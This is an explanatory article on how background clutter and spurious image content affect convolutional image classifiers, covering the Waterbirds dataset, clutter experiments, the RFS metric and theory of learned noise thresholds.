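# Background clutter and spurious image content in convolutional image classifiers

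## What do "background", "clutter" and "shortcut" mean for a convolutional network?

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model used mostly on images. In image classification, it learns from a large set of labeled examples to give a photograph one label, such as "cow" or "waterbird". The label names an object, but the network receives every pixel, including the grass under the cow and the sea behind the bird. Some of these surroundings have nothing to do with the label. Others appear with the label so often in the examples that a network can score well by detecting them and making little use of the animal.

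A network that relies on the background can fail when an animal appears in a different setting. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes networks that recognise cows on grassland but fail on a cow on a beach. It also notes that a network can mistake an empty green hillside for a herd of grazing sheep. The survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lists several names for research on this problem, including spurious correlation, dataset bias, group robustness and simplicity bias.

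### From patches to a class score

A convolutional network compares patches of an image with learned patterns. Each pattern is stored in a filter, a small grid of weights, often three pixels by three. The network lays the filter over a patch, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. The sum is large when the patch resembles the pattern. The network repeats this at every position, which produces a map of the filter's responses over the whole image. It then adds a learned constant to each response and applies a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. As a result, only responses above some threshold get through.

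The next layer applies its own filters to these maps instead of to pixels, so it responds to combinations, such as edges that form a curve, or curves and textures that together look like a beak or a wave. With each layer, a single response depends on a larger patch of the original picture. After the last of these layers, many networks average each filter's responses over all positions, a step called pooling. The resulting list of numbers is the network's *representation* of the image. A final linear layer computes a score for each class by multiplying these numbers by that class's weights and adding up the results. The network's answer is the class with the highest score.

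Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, wrote the score of a class $c$ in two equivalent ways:

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k u_{c,k} \Big( \sum_p r_k(p) \Big) = \sum_p \Big( \sum_k u_{c,k} \, r_k(p) \Big)$$

Here $r_k(p)$ is the response of filter $k$ in the last convolutional layer at position $p$, and $u_{c,k}$ is the weight that links this filter to class $c$. The right-hand form sums over positions and uses the same weights at each one, whether the position is on the bird or on the water behind it. The design does not mark which patches belong to the object.

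For example, suppose the last layer has 7 × 7 = 49 positions. A filter for wings responds with 5 at the four positions that the bird covers, and a filter for ripples responds with 1 at the other 45. If both filters have weight 1 for "waterbird", the wing filter adds 20 to the score and the ripple filter adds 45.

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built networks called BagNets. Each position in a BagNet's last layer depends on a patch of at most 33 × 33 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide, and the class score is the average of the evidence from all patches. The best BagNet still had the correct label among its top five guesses for 87.6% of test images from ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes of photographs. Maps of the evidence showed that such a network may or may not use the background. The forest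 behind a deer contributed almost nothing. For the tench, a large fish, strong evidence often came from fingers in front of a greenish background, because photographs of tench typically show the fish held up as a trophy.

Ordinary networks are less strictly local. Brendel and Bethge found few interactions between image parts more than 30 pixels apart in VGG-16, a 16-layer network, but more in deeper and more accurate networks. Depending on its training, a deep layer can therefore contain a filter that responds to a wing only where it borders water, or filters that don't respond to water at all.

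### Standard training

Training adjusts the weights so that the network makes fewer errors on the examples. Take two classes, coded $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and a network whose output $f(x; W)$ for an image $x$ and weights $W$ gives the predicted class by its sign. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation*, state the goal as minimising the average loss over $N$ training images:

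$$L(W) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(y_i f(x_i; W)\big), \qquad \ell(z) = \log(1 + e^{-z})$$

The loss $\ell$ is close to zero when the output is far on the correct side and grows as the output moves to the wrong side. Gradient descent computes the direction in which the average loss falls fastest, moves all weights a small step that way, and repeats. This is *standard training*, also known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Every image counts equally in the average, with a factor of $1/N$, so a pattern that works on most images can lower the loss even if it fails on the rest. The label is one word for the whole photograph, and the formula has no term for where in the picture the evidence lies.

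### Waterbirds: a dataset with a known background problem

In natural photographs it is hard to tell how much of a network's score comes from the object and how much from its surroundings. To control both, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They took a collection of bird photographs with pixel-level outlines, cut out each bird and pasted it onto a scene from a second collection. The water scenes showed ocean or natural lakes, and the land scenes showed bamboo or broadleaf forest. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as albatrosses, gulls, pelicans and mallards, became the class "waterbird", and all other species became "landbird". In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class had the matching background and 5% had the other one.

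The *foreground* of an image is the pixels inside the outline of the labeled object, and the *background* is all the other pixels. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) write the foreground of an image $x$ as $x \odot m$ and the background as $x \odot (1-m)$. The mask $m$ is a grid with 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication.

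A *core feature* is a property of the labelled object that determines the label, such as the shape of a gull's bill. A *spurious feature* is image content that predicts the label in the training data but does not determine it, so the correlation may not hold in new images. In the Waterbirds dataset, the spurious feature is the water or forest behind the bird.

Two classes and two backgrounds make four *groups*. The supplement to *ExMap* (2024), a paper on a method for finding such groups, lists their sizes:

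| Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land (majority) | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water (minority) | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land (minority) | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water (majority) | 1,057 | 642 |
| Total | 4,795 | 5,794 |

The usual link between bird and background holds in the majority groups and fails in the minority groups. A rule that uses only the background, predicting "waterbird" for water and "landbird" for land, is therefore right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95%. All 240 errors are in the two minority groups, where the rule gets every image wrong. Always predicting "landbird" would be right 77% of the time. A land background is stronger evidence than a water background. Of the training birds on land, 98% are landbirds, but only 85% of those on water are waterbirds, because landbirds outnumber waterbirds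 by more than three to one.

The 95% average doesn't show that the background rule misclassifies every image of two kinds. Sagawa and colleagues therefore also report *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy in any single group, which is zero for the background rule.

Worst-group accuracy needs enough test images in every group, so the test set splits each class evenly between land and water. With the training set's 95/5 split, only about 64 test images would show a waterbird on land, and a single error would change that group's accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points. The even split also lowers the background rule's average accuracy to exactly 50%. Sagawa and colleagues weight the four group accuracies by the groups' shares of the training set, which brings the rule back to 95%, whereas Roder and Schweighofer report the plain average. Average accuracies on Waterbirds from different papers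 may therefore not be comparable, but the weighting does not affect worst-group accuracy.

A real network falls somewhere between the background rule and a bird expert. Sagawa and colleagues used standard training on a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer convolutional network, and it reached a weighted average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. Flaws in the dataset may explain some of the worst-group errors. *MaskTune* (2022), a paper on another training method, reports that some background scenes already contained birds, so a picture labeled "landbird" could show both kinds, and that some land species were labeled as waterbirds because of similar names. After corrections, standard training reached 80.8% on the worst group. The corrections may not explain the whole rise, because Roder and Schweighofer obtained 74.9% from standard training on a training set with the original group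 sizes. Differences in training settings alone can probably shift the figure by many points.

### Shortcuts

The background rule is a *shortcut*, a decision rule that works on the training distribution by using a spurious feature and fails when that feature's correlation with the label changes. The term shortcut learning comes from Geirhos and colleagues, who used it to group failures that earlier authors had discussed separately under names such as dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect, which is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language.

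An overfitted decision rule works on the training images but fails on new images from the same source. A shortcut works on both but fails on images that differ systematically from the training set. The intended rule works on all three kinds of image. Most benchmarks draw their training and test images from one source, so a high score doesn't show whether a network has learned a shortcut or the intended rule.

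Geirhos and colleagues give the toy example of a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A small fully connected network, which has a separate weight for every pixel position, learned to classify the shapes by location. It did well on new images with the same arrangement but fell to chance when the arrangement changed. They add that a convolutional network's design would prevent this shortcut. It applies the same filters everywhere, and pooling discards position. This doesn't prevent the network from relying on the background, since a filter that responds to the texture of water will do so wherever the water is.

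Deng and colleagues use a simplified model in which they can prove results. An image is a set of patches in any order. One patch carries the core feature, $\beta_c \, y \, v_c$, another carries the spurious feature, $\beta_s \, a \, v_s$, and the rest are random noise. The patterns $v_c$ and $v_s$ have length 1 and are at right angles, and $\beta_c$ and $\beta_s$ are their strengths. The true label $y$ and the class suggested by the background, $a$, are each $+1$ or $-1$, and they agree with probability $\alpha > 1/2$. A network that always predicts $a$ has an accuracy of $\alpha$ and a worst-group accuracy of 0. Setting $\alpha = 0.95$ gives the earlier Waterbirds calculation.

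### Clutter, spurious background and reliable context

The noise patches in that model stand for *clutter*, background content that is statistically independent of the label. Recognizable content, such as patterned wallpaper or a chair behind a dog, is also clutter if it is equally common with every label.

In a small training set, clutter can match the labels by chance. Suppose a texture has a one-half chance of appearing in each of ten images, whatever the label. The chance that it appears in every image of a given class and in no others is 1 in 1,024, so about five out of 5,000 such textures will do so. Ye and colleagues count this kind of sampling noise as a source of spurious correlations. An ordinary test on new images reveals that the match was a coincidence, because it does not recur.

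A *spurious background* recurs in new images from the same source. It is linked to the label only because of how people happened to gather the data, through the scenes they photographed or the groups they included in large numbers. The test images share this link, so using the shortcut raises the classifier's score on an ordinary test. The link breaks in images that were gathered differently.

*Reliable context* also predicts the label without being part of the object, but the link holds wherever the classifier will be used. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives an example from outside image classification, in which tidal range and the brightness of the night are correlated because the phase of the moon governs both. Neither causes the other, so statisticians would call the correlation spurious. But it is stable, and a model could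 predict tidal range from the brightness of the night reasonably well.

Machine-learning researchers seldom use "spurious" in the statistician's sense. Of 287 papers that Bell and Wang examined, 44% treated a correlation as spurious because it fails to generalise to new data and 36% because it is irrelevant to the task. Only 4% used a causal definition. Waterbirds relies on a judgement of relevance, that the scene should not count when identifying the kind of bird. Bell and Wang point out that when papers appeal to new data, they rarely say which data they mean, and that no correlation holds under every conceivable change.

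The same background can be reliable context in one use and spurious in another. In an app for anglers who photograph their catch, fingers around a fish are useful evidence that the fish is a tench. An underwater camera that counts fish in a river will never record a hand, so a network that depends on fingers to recognize tench will miss them there.

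## What happens when clutter unrelated to the label is added to an image?

Adding clutter can lower a convolutional network's accuracy by a few percentage points or eliminate half of its correct answers. Much of the difference depends on whether the training images contained that kind of clutter. If they did, gradient descent adjusted the weights to reduce the errors it caused. If the clutter first appears at test time, training has done nothing to suppress the network's responses to it. Experiments that include the clutter in training therefore measure how well a network can learn to ignore it, while those that add it only at test time measure how it affects a network that has not been trained to do so.

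### Clutter that is present in training

Some early tests used MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits on a black background. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Deep Architectures*, Larochelle, Erhan and colleagues (2007) replaced the black with random pixel values between 0 and 255 in one variant, and with a patch from one of 20 black-and-white pictures found on the internet in another. They chose the background without regard to the digit, so it carried no information about the label. Each variant had 10,000 training images and 50,000 test images, with backgrounds generated the same way in both sets.

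The table combines test errors from two papers because Larochelle and colleagues did not test convolutional networks. *Convexified Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), a paper on a new training method, tested ordinary convolutional networks on the same variants for comparison. The deep belief network in the second row was trained first to model the images without labels and then to classify them.

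| Network | Plain digits | Random-noise background | Photographic background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 4.69% | 20.04% | 27.41% |
| Deep belief network, three hidden layers | 3.11% | 6.73% | 16.31% |
| One convolutional layer | 3.37% | 9.83% | 14.23% |
| Two convolutional layers | 2.11% | 5.64% | 10.17% |

A network with two convolutional layers still classified about 90% of the digits correctly on photographic backgrounds, although its error was almost five times as high as on plain digits. The network with one convolutional layer made about half as many errors as the fully connected one on both kinds of background. Sharing filters across positions probably explains much of this advantage, since a fully connected network has to learn separately what to ignore at each position. But the convolutional networks also received images with normalised contrast, which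 may have helped them.

Photographic backgrounds harmed every network in the table more than random noise did. Larochelle and colleagues suspected that correlation between neighbouring pixels was the reason. To test this, they made six sets of noise backgrounds that differed only in the strength of this correlation. In every set, a pixel was equally likely to take any brightness. All three models they tested made more errors as the correlation increased. Correlated noise forms blobs and edges, which are probably easier to confuse with pen strokes than isolated specks are.

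In *Recurrent Models of Visual Attention*, Mnih, Heess and colleagues (2014) placed a handwritten digit at a random position in a larger blank image and scattered 8 × 8-pixel fragments of other handwritten digits around it. A small network with one convolutional layer had to name the complete digit. On 60 × 60-pixel images, its error was 2.31% without fragments and 7.83% with four. The fragments covered at most 7% of the image, so even a small amount of clutter can increase error if it resembles the object.

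The network's error was 16.51% on images of 100 × 100 pixels with eight fragments. The extra clutter may not be the only cause, because the images were also larger and Mnih and colleagues had cut the network's hidden layer from 256 units to 86 to keep the number of weights similar.

The task was designed to test a different model, which processes a sequence of small patches and chooses the position of each from what it has processed so far. Using eight patches per image, this model had an error of 5.23% on images with four clutter fragments and 10.83% on images with eight. Both errors were lower than the convolutional network's, but even four fragments nearly tripled the model's error from about 1.9% on clean images. Later models did much better on this benchmark. *Enriched Deep Recurrent Visual Attention Model for Multiple Object Recognition* (2017) reports less than half the previous lowest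 error on the 100 × 100 images. The error rates from 2007 to 2016 are therefore weak evidence of how well a large modern network could learn the same tasks.

### Clutter that appears only at test time

In human vision, *crowding* is the failure to recognise an object when other objects are close to it, even though nothing covers it and the person can recognise it alone. Volokitin, Roig and Poggio (2017), in *Do Deep Neural Networks Suffer from Crowding?*, looked for a similar effect in convolutional networks. They trained networks on isolated even digits and tested them with one or two other characters, called flankers, beside the digit. Accuracy fell when they added flankers or moved them closer.

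The harm also depended on the kind of flanker. Odd digits did slightly more harm than handwritten characters from other alphabets, which look less like the targets. Printed letters in decorative fonts did the most harm, although they look least like handwritten digits. These letters have many more edges and about twice as many white pixels, which Volokitin and colleagues argue makes them more likely to activate the network's filters.

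Each digit in this experiment was 120 pixels wide in an image 1,920 pixels wide. The researchers shrank the images to 60 pixels wide before feeding them to the network, which left each digit less than four pixels wide. A filter of 5 × 5 pixels could hardly cover a digit without also covering part of a close flanker, so the size of the effect may not be the same in photographs where the object fills much of the frame.

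Volokitin and colleagues also trained networks on digits with a flanker on each side, always at the same distance. These networks recognised digits better with flankers at that distance than without any. When the researchers doubled the distance, accuracy fell below its level for isolated digits. They concluded that a network would need training on every possible arrangement of flankers, which is infeasible, but their experiment does not establish this because the training images contained only one arrangement. Mnih and colleagues scattered their fragments at random, and their networks were fairly accurate on arrangements that were not in the training images. Training with varied clutter can evidently prepare a network for new arrangements of the same kind of clutter, though perhaps not for a new kind.

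In human crowding, adding more shapes around the flankers in some displays makes the target easier to recognise again, which a simple account of interference does not predict. *MindSet* (2024), a collection of psychological tests for neural networks, includes images for checking whether a network shows this effect.

Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, tested how clutter affects object detectors, networks that draw a box around each object in a scene and name it. They cut an object out of one photograph, pasted it into another and moved it across the scene step by step. In a living room, a detector missed a pasted elephant at many positions and labelled it a chair at one. At some positions, the elephant also made the detector miss a cup or a book elsewhere in the scene and change another object's label from "chair" to "couch".

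One study measured how often a pasted object changes an object detector's results by comparing the boxes around the original objects before and after pasting, for 29 photographs and many positions in each. With a fairly loose criterion for a match, the results changed at 20.6% of positions. The figure fell to 4.5% when the study counted only positions where the pasted object did not overlap any original object. Most of the changes therefore involved overlap, which hides part of an object as well as adding clutter. The 4.5% is better evidence for interference at a distance, but some of it may come from a step that is specific to detectors. Detectors discard boxes that overlap a higher-scoring box, so losing one box can bring back another. Pasting also creates sharp outlines that ordinary photographs lack.

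In *Time for a Background Check!*, Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020) replaced the whole background of each image and kept the object. On VOC12, a set of everyday photographs, classification accuracy fell from 95% with the original backgrounds to 75% with white ones and 46% with textures. On Caltech101, a set of object photographs, it fell from 94% to 85% with white backgrounds and 74% with textures. They also tested 32 networks on ImageNet images and again found large drops, but the drops were smaller in networks that were more accurate on the original images.

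Replacing a background removes scenery that may have helped the network and adds something new. A white background adds almost no patterns, so most of the loss with white probably comes from the missing scenery or from the unusual look of an object on white. Textures remove the same scenery but also add patterns, so the further loss with textures, 29 percentage points on VOC12 and 11 on Caltech101, is a rough estimate of the harm from the patterns.

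In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) also found that accuracy was about 12 to 16 points lower for objects on neutral backgrounds (black, white or noise), with little difference among the three. Noise itself may therefore do little to reduce the accuracy of a network trained on photographs, while a texture with strong, repeated patterns can reduce it a lot. New objects can also affect networks that do not classify images. In *SIR* (2026), a paper on robot learning, adding three to nine unfamiliar objects to a scene lowered the performance of image-based robot controllers by 3.3% on average.

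### Noise in the foreground or the background only

Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, compared the effects of noise on the object and on its surroundings. They built RIVAL10, a dataset of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, with an outline of the object in each. Let $m$ again be the object mask, and let $n$ be an image of noise in which every pixel value comes independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The two noisy versions of a photograph $x$ are

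$$\tilde{x}_{fg} = \text{clip}(x + n \odot m), \qquad \tilde{x}_{bg} = \text{clip}(x + n \odot (1-m))$$

where "clip" limits pixel values to the range from 0 to 1. Because the noise adds to the pixels instead of replacing them, much of the original content remains visible at low noise levels. Moayeri and colleagues used seven levels, from $\sigma = 30/255$ to $210/255$, and drew fresh noise ten times per image at each level. They took networks that others had already trained, kept their weights fixed and trained only a new final layer on clean RIVAL10 images. All the networks had more than 90% accuracy on clean test images and met the noise only at test time.

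Let $a_{fg}$ be the accuracy with noise on the foreground, $a_{bg}$ the accuracy with noise on the background, and $\bar a$ the mean of the two. *Relative foreground sensitivity* (RFS) is

$$\text{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg} - a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\, 1-\bar a)}$$

The numerator is positive when noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise around it does. The denominator is the largest gap possible with the same mean accuracy. Without it, a network that resists noise everywhere would get a low value simply because both accuracies are close to 100%.

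For example, a network with 85% accuracy under background noise and 65% under foreground noise has a mean accuracy of 75%. The largest possible gap with that mean is 50 points, between 100% and 50%, so the RFS is $0.20 / 0.50 = 0.4$. A network with accuracies of 60% and 40% has the same 20-point gap, but its RFS is only 0.2 because a mean of 50% allows a gap of 100 points. RFS ranges from −1, when accuracy is lower under background noise by the largest possible gap (as when only background noise causes errors), to +1, when accuracy is lower under foreground noise by the largest possible gap.

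On average, the networks were more sensitive to noise on the foreground than on the background, but how they were trained made a large difference. Among ResNets, the family that includes the ResNet-50 used on Waterbirds, the lowest RFS came from adversarial training, which exposes a network to tiny pixel changes designed to cause errors. This surprised Moayeri and colleagues because earlier work had linked reliance on backgrounds to vulnerability to such changes. The strength of the changes used in training had little effect on the RFS. The next lowest RFS came from SimCLR, which trains a network without labels to give similar representations to two altered copies of one image.

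Moayeri and colleagues also tested vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and let each patch draw on information from all the others. As the noise grew stronger, the transformers' RFS rose, meaning that they became less sensitive to the background relative to the foreground. The ResNets' RFS stayed roughly the same.

The object's class also mattered. In several networks, noise on the background impaired the classification of many ship photographs more than noise on the ship did. Maps of the image regions that most influenced the answer highlighted water and coasts for ships, and twigs and branches for birds. But the average overlap between these maps and the object was similar across networks, even when their RFS differed widely.

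A low RFS could mean that the noise degraded background scenery the network uses, or that it added patterns that misled the network. Moayeri and colleagues interpret it mainly as a sign that the network uses the background. A second test supports this interpretation. When they turned the background a uniform grey, which removes the scenery and adds few patterns, the adversarially trained ResNets and SimCLR again lost the most accuracy. The larger number of pixels in many backgrounds is also unlikely to explain the RFS ranking, since the results were nearly identical when they gave the foreground and background the same total amount of noise.

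### How clutter changes the class score

Clutter can change a network's answer even if it covers none of the object. The simplest way is through pooling. In a network of the kind that Zhou and colleagues analysed, the difference between the score of the correct class $c$ and that of another class $d$ splits into two sums:

$$\text{score}(c) - \text{score}(d) = \sum_{p \,\in\, \text{object}} g(p) + \sum_{p \,\in\, \text{clutter}} g(p), \qquad g(p) = \sum_k (u_{c,k} - u_{d,k})\, r_k(p)$$

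Here $g(p)$ is the evidence at position $p$ for class $c$ over class $d$. Clutter that adds equally to both scores does not change the answer. The classifier makes an error when the clutter adds enough evidence for $d$ over $c$ to outweigh the evidence from the object.

Suppose the object covers four of 49 positions and contributes 5 at each, for a total of 20. At each of the other 45 positions, the clutter contributes a normally distributed random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If these amounts are independent, they largely cancel. Their sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{45} \approx 6.7$ and outweighs the object in about one image in 700. If one texture fills the background and contributes the same random amount at all 45 positions, nothing cancels. The sum then has a standard deviation of 45, and the network is wrong in about one image in three. This may partly explain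 why textures and photographic backgrounds do more harm than independent noise.

Clutter close to an object can also change the responses to the object itself, because a deep-layer filter's response at the object's position also depends on what lies next to it. Rosenfeld and colleagues showed this with a partly hidden cat that a detector labelled a zebra. Blacking out everything outside the cat's bounding box left the label unchanged. When they also blacked out the pixels inside the box that did not belong to the cat, the label became "cat". They then filled the area outside the box with random noise, and the label changed to "dog", although the cat's pixels never changed.

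Volokitin and colleagues used max pooling, which keeps only the largest response in each neighbourhood, so a response to clutter can replace the response to the object only if it is larger. This fits their finding that closer flankers did more harm, and that letters with many edges did the most harm.

*An image-computable model of speeded decision-making* (2024) examined 75 networks that had to respond to a target and ignore the flankers around it. Accuracy depended more on whether the flankers matched the target in networks whose representations of the two overlapped more. This held from the fourth convolutional layer onwards. It is a correlation across networks, so it doesn't prove that the overlap caused the errors.

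An added object can also belong to a class that the network knows. An elephant pasted into a living room does not change whether the room contains a chair, but it activates filters that training has linked to "elephant". In a classifier that gives one answer per image, the elephant competes with the chair. *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) found a strong form of this competition in CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. The test photographs showed 2.9 labelled objects on average, but CLIP usually responded to only the most prominent one. If the label names a less prominent object, such a model can be marked wrong for correctly recognising another.

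## How can a convolutional network learn to ignore clutter?

Pooling adds up a filter's responses to the object and to everything around it, so a lot of clutter can outweigh the object even if each patch of clutter produces only a weak response. A network can avoid this by setting weak responses to zero before adding them up. A ReLU does this if the *bias*, a learned constant added to each response, is negative. Karp, Winston and colleagues (2021), in *Local Signal Adaptivity*, proved that gradient descent finds a suitable filter and bias in a simple model of images. Local signal adaptivity is their term for the ability to find the informative patch in each image and suppress the rest.

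### One signal patch among many noise patches

In this model, an image $X$ consists of $k+1$ patches, each a list of $d$ numbers. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One patch contains the signal, a fixed pattern $w^\star$ of length 1 multiplied by the label, and every other patch contains independent Gaussian noise:

$$X_i = \begin{cases} y\,w^\star & \text{if } i = i^\star \\ \varepsilon_i \sim N(0, \sigma^2 I_d) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \text{with } \sigma = \frac{\log k}{\sqrt{k}}$$

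The signal's position $i^\star$ can be anywhere and can change from image to image. The noise patches are clutter, since they are independent of the label.

Suppose a network already has the ideal filter, $w^\star$. The filter's response to the signal patch is $y$, and its response to each noise patch is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. A linear rule adds the responses and outputs the sign of the total. The noise in that total has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{k}\,\sigma = \log k$, while the signal contributes only 1 or −1. The linear rule therefore does badly even with the ideal filter.

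With $k = 10{,}000$ noise patches, each noise response has a standard deviation of 0.092, so the signal is about eleven times as strong as a typical noise response. But the sum of the noise responses has a standard deviation of 9.2, so the linear rule gets about 46% of images wrong. Karp and colleagues put the error at 49% or more, which is correct only for $k$ above about $10^{17}$.

A *soft threshold* at level $t$ sets every response between $-t$ and $t$ to zero and moves all other responses towards zero by $t$. At $t = 0.5$, the signal shrinks from 1 to 0.5. A noise response stays nonzero only if it is more than 5.4 standard deviations from zero, so the expected number of nonzero noise responses among the 10,000 patches is about 0.0006. The table shows the effect of other thresholds in the same example.

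| Threshold | Remaining signal | Average number of surviving noise patches | Standard deviation of summed noise | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 10,000 | 9.2 | 46% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 2,800 | 3.2 | 39% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 300 | 0.76 | 15% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 11 | 0.11 | below 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0006 | 0.0005 | below 0.01% |

The network that Karp and colleagues analysed combines two ReLUs to form a soft threshold:

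$$f_{w,b}(X) = \sum_{i=1}^{k+1} \Big[ \text{ReLU}\big(\langle w, X_i \rangle + b\big) - \text{ReLU}\big(-\langle w, X_i \rangle + b\big) \Big]$$

Here $\langle w, X_i \rangle$ is the response of the filter $w$ to patch $i$, and $b$ is the bias. If $b$ is negative, the expression in brackets is the response after a soft threshold at level $|b|$. If $b$ is zero, the expression is the response itself, and the network is the linear rule. A positive $b$ is worse than zero because it doubles weak responses but increases strong ones only by $b$.

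Training starts with $b = 0$ and a tiny random filter, so the network is initially a linear rule with an almost useless filter. It has to learn both the pattern and the threshold.

### How training finds the filter and the threshold

Karp and colleagues trained the network by gradient descent on the same logistic loss as in standard training, with a fresh batch of images at every step. To simplify the proof, they made the learning rate, which sets the step size, $k$ times smaller for the bias than for the filter.

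The filter first turns towards the signal. Let $c = \langle w, w^\star \rangle$ be its alignment with the signal pattern. The signal patch always has the sign of the label, so it raises $c$ by a roughly constant amount per step. The noise patches lower $c$, because a larger $c$ also amplifies the noise in the total, but this effect is at most proportional to $|c| \log^3 k$. The signal therefore has the larger effect while $c$ is well below $1/\log^3 k$, so $c$ grows to about $1/\log^4 k$ and never again falls far below that level. The part of the filter perpendicular to $w^\star$ responds only to noise. On average, each step shrinks this part, and the random variation between batches is too small to make it grow much.

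The bias then falls. A lower bias weakens the response to the signal, which raises the loss, but it also weakens every noise response that is still above the threshold. The loss function gives the most weight to images the network gets wrong or nearly wrong. In those images, the surviving noise tends to push the output towards the wrong class, so reducing it lowers the loss. Very early in training, the filter is too weak for noise to matter, and the bias rises slightly above zero. Once $c$ is large enough, reducing the noise lowers the loss more than weakening the signal raises it, and the bias becomes negative.

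The hardest part of the proof is showing that the bias does not stop falling too soon. Karp and colleagues showed that if the network still misclassifies more than 1% of images, enough noise passes the threshold for the next training step to lower the bias further. Meanwhile, $c$ stays below a fixed limit, so the ratio $|b|/c$, which measures the threshold relative to signal strength, grows until the error is at most 1%. In a simulation with 1,000 noise patches, this ratio and the test accuracy rose together.

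Their Theorem 1 applies to all sufficiently large $k$. With high probability, the trained network has an error of at most 0.01, and the number of images and steps it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of $k$. The theorem does not specify that power, so we can't use it to calculate how many images a real task would take.

The network's design also makes the task easier by building in a soft threshold. Each filter appears with both signs, and the output weights are fixed at $+1$ and $-1$, so training only has to set the threshold's level. Karp and colleagues left open whether a network that also trains its output weights would learn the threshold on its own.

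Ahn, Bubeck and colleagues (2022), in *Learning threshold neurons via the "edge of stability"*, found that this can depend on the learning rate. In their model, the input is a list of $d$ noisy numbers, one of which also contains the signal. The network learns a bias $b$ and two output weights, $a^+$ and $a^-$:

$$f(x) = a^- \sum_{i=1}^d \text{ReLU}(-x_i + b) + a^+ \sum_{i=1}^d \text{ReLU}(x_i + b)$$

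For a simplified version of the training process, they proved that the bias stays close to zero if the learning rate is below $8\pi/d^2$ and becomes clearly negative if the learning rate is above that threshold, which is about 0.0006 for $d = 200$.

The noise adds nearly the same amount to both sums, so its average effect on the output is proportional to $a^- + a^+$. Gradient descent can reduce this effect by moving $a^- + a^+$ towards zero or by lowering the bias. With small steps, $a^- + a^+$ reaches zero before the bias has moved much, and the bias then stops falling. With large steps, $a^- + a^+$ repeatedly overshoots zero while the bias keeps falling. This mechanism is absent from the model of Karp and colleagues because its output weights add up to zero from the start. In that model, random differences between the two sums drive the bias down.

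Ahn and colleagues also saw biases fall in an 18-layer ResNet when they trained it on photographs with a large learning rate. *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (2022) reports that with a small learning rate, the early and middle layers of such a network stay very close to their random initial values. A network trained with a very small learning rate may therefore fit its training images without learning to filter out noise.

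A threshold separates patches only by how strongly the filter responds to them, so it cannot remove clutter that produces as strong a response as the object. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the object's response is 1, so the object adds 0.5 after thresholding. A texture with a response of 0.4 at every position has no effect, even if it fills the image. A texture with a response of 0.6 adds 0.1 at each position, so six such positions outweigh the object. A network needs a different filter to ignore such clutter, and a model with only one signal pattern and one filter has no alternative.

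The proof also requires the clutter to be independent of the label. If a background patch predicted the label, it would affect the filter as the signal patch does, so training would strengthen the filter's response to it.

### Why fixed random features fail

A kernel method also classifies images by adding up weighted features, but its features are fixed before training and only the weights change. One example is the *neural tangent kernel* (NTK) of a network, the linear model obtained by fixing the network's features at their random initial values. Under certain conditions, a very wide network behaves almost exactly like its NTK. Because the NTK's features are fixed, comparing a network with its NTK shows what the network gains by changing its features during training.

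For the network above, extended to $m$ filters, or *channels*, Karp and colleagues define the NTK as

$$k_w(X) = \sum_i \sum_{j=1}^{m} \langle w_j, X_i \rangle \cdot \mathbf{1}\Big[\, \big|\langle w_j^{(0)}, X_i \rangle\big| + b_j \ge 0 \,\Big]$$

The last factor is a gate that equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the weights $w_j$, but whether a gate opens depends on how well the patch matches $w_j^{(0)}$, a random pattern that never changes.

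Theorem 2 assumes that $\sigma^2 = 1/d$ and that $m$ stays constant as $k$ grows. For large enough $k$, the NTK misclassifies at least 10% of images, with a probability of at least 99.9% over the random patterns. This holds for every choice of weights and biases, so more training images would not help.

The gates fail because they respond about as strongly to noise as to the signal. In $d$ dimensions, a random pattern of length 1 typically responds to the signal patch with a value of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. Its response to a noise patch has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, which is also $1/\sqrt{d}$. If the biases let the signal through, they also let through a constant fraction of the noise patches. The summed noise then outweighs the signal, as it did in the linear rule. In the example with $k = 10{,}000$, both responses are about 0.092, whereas the trained filter's response to the signal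 is 1.

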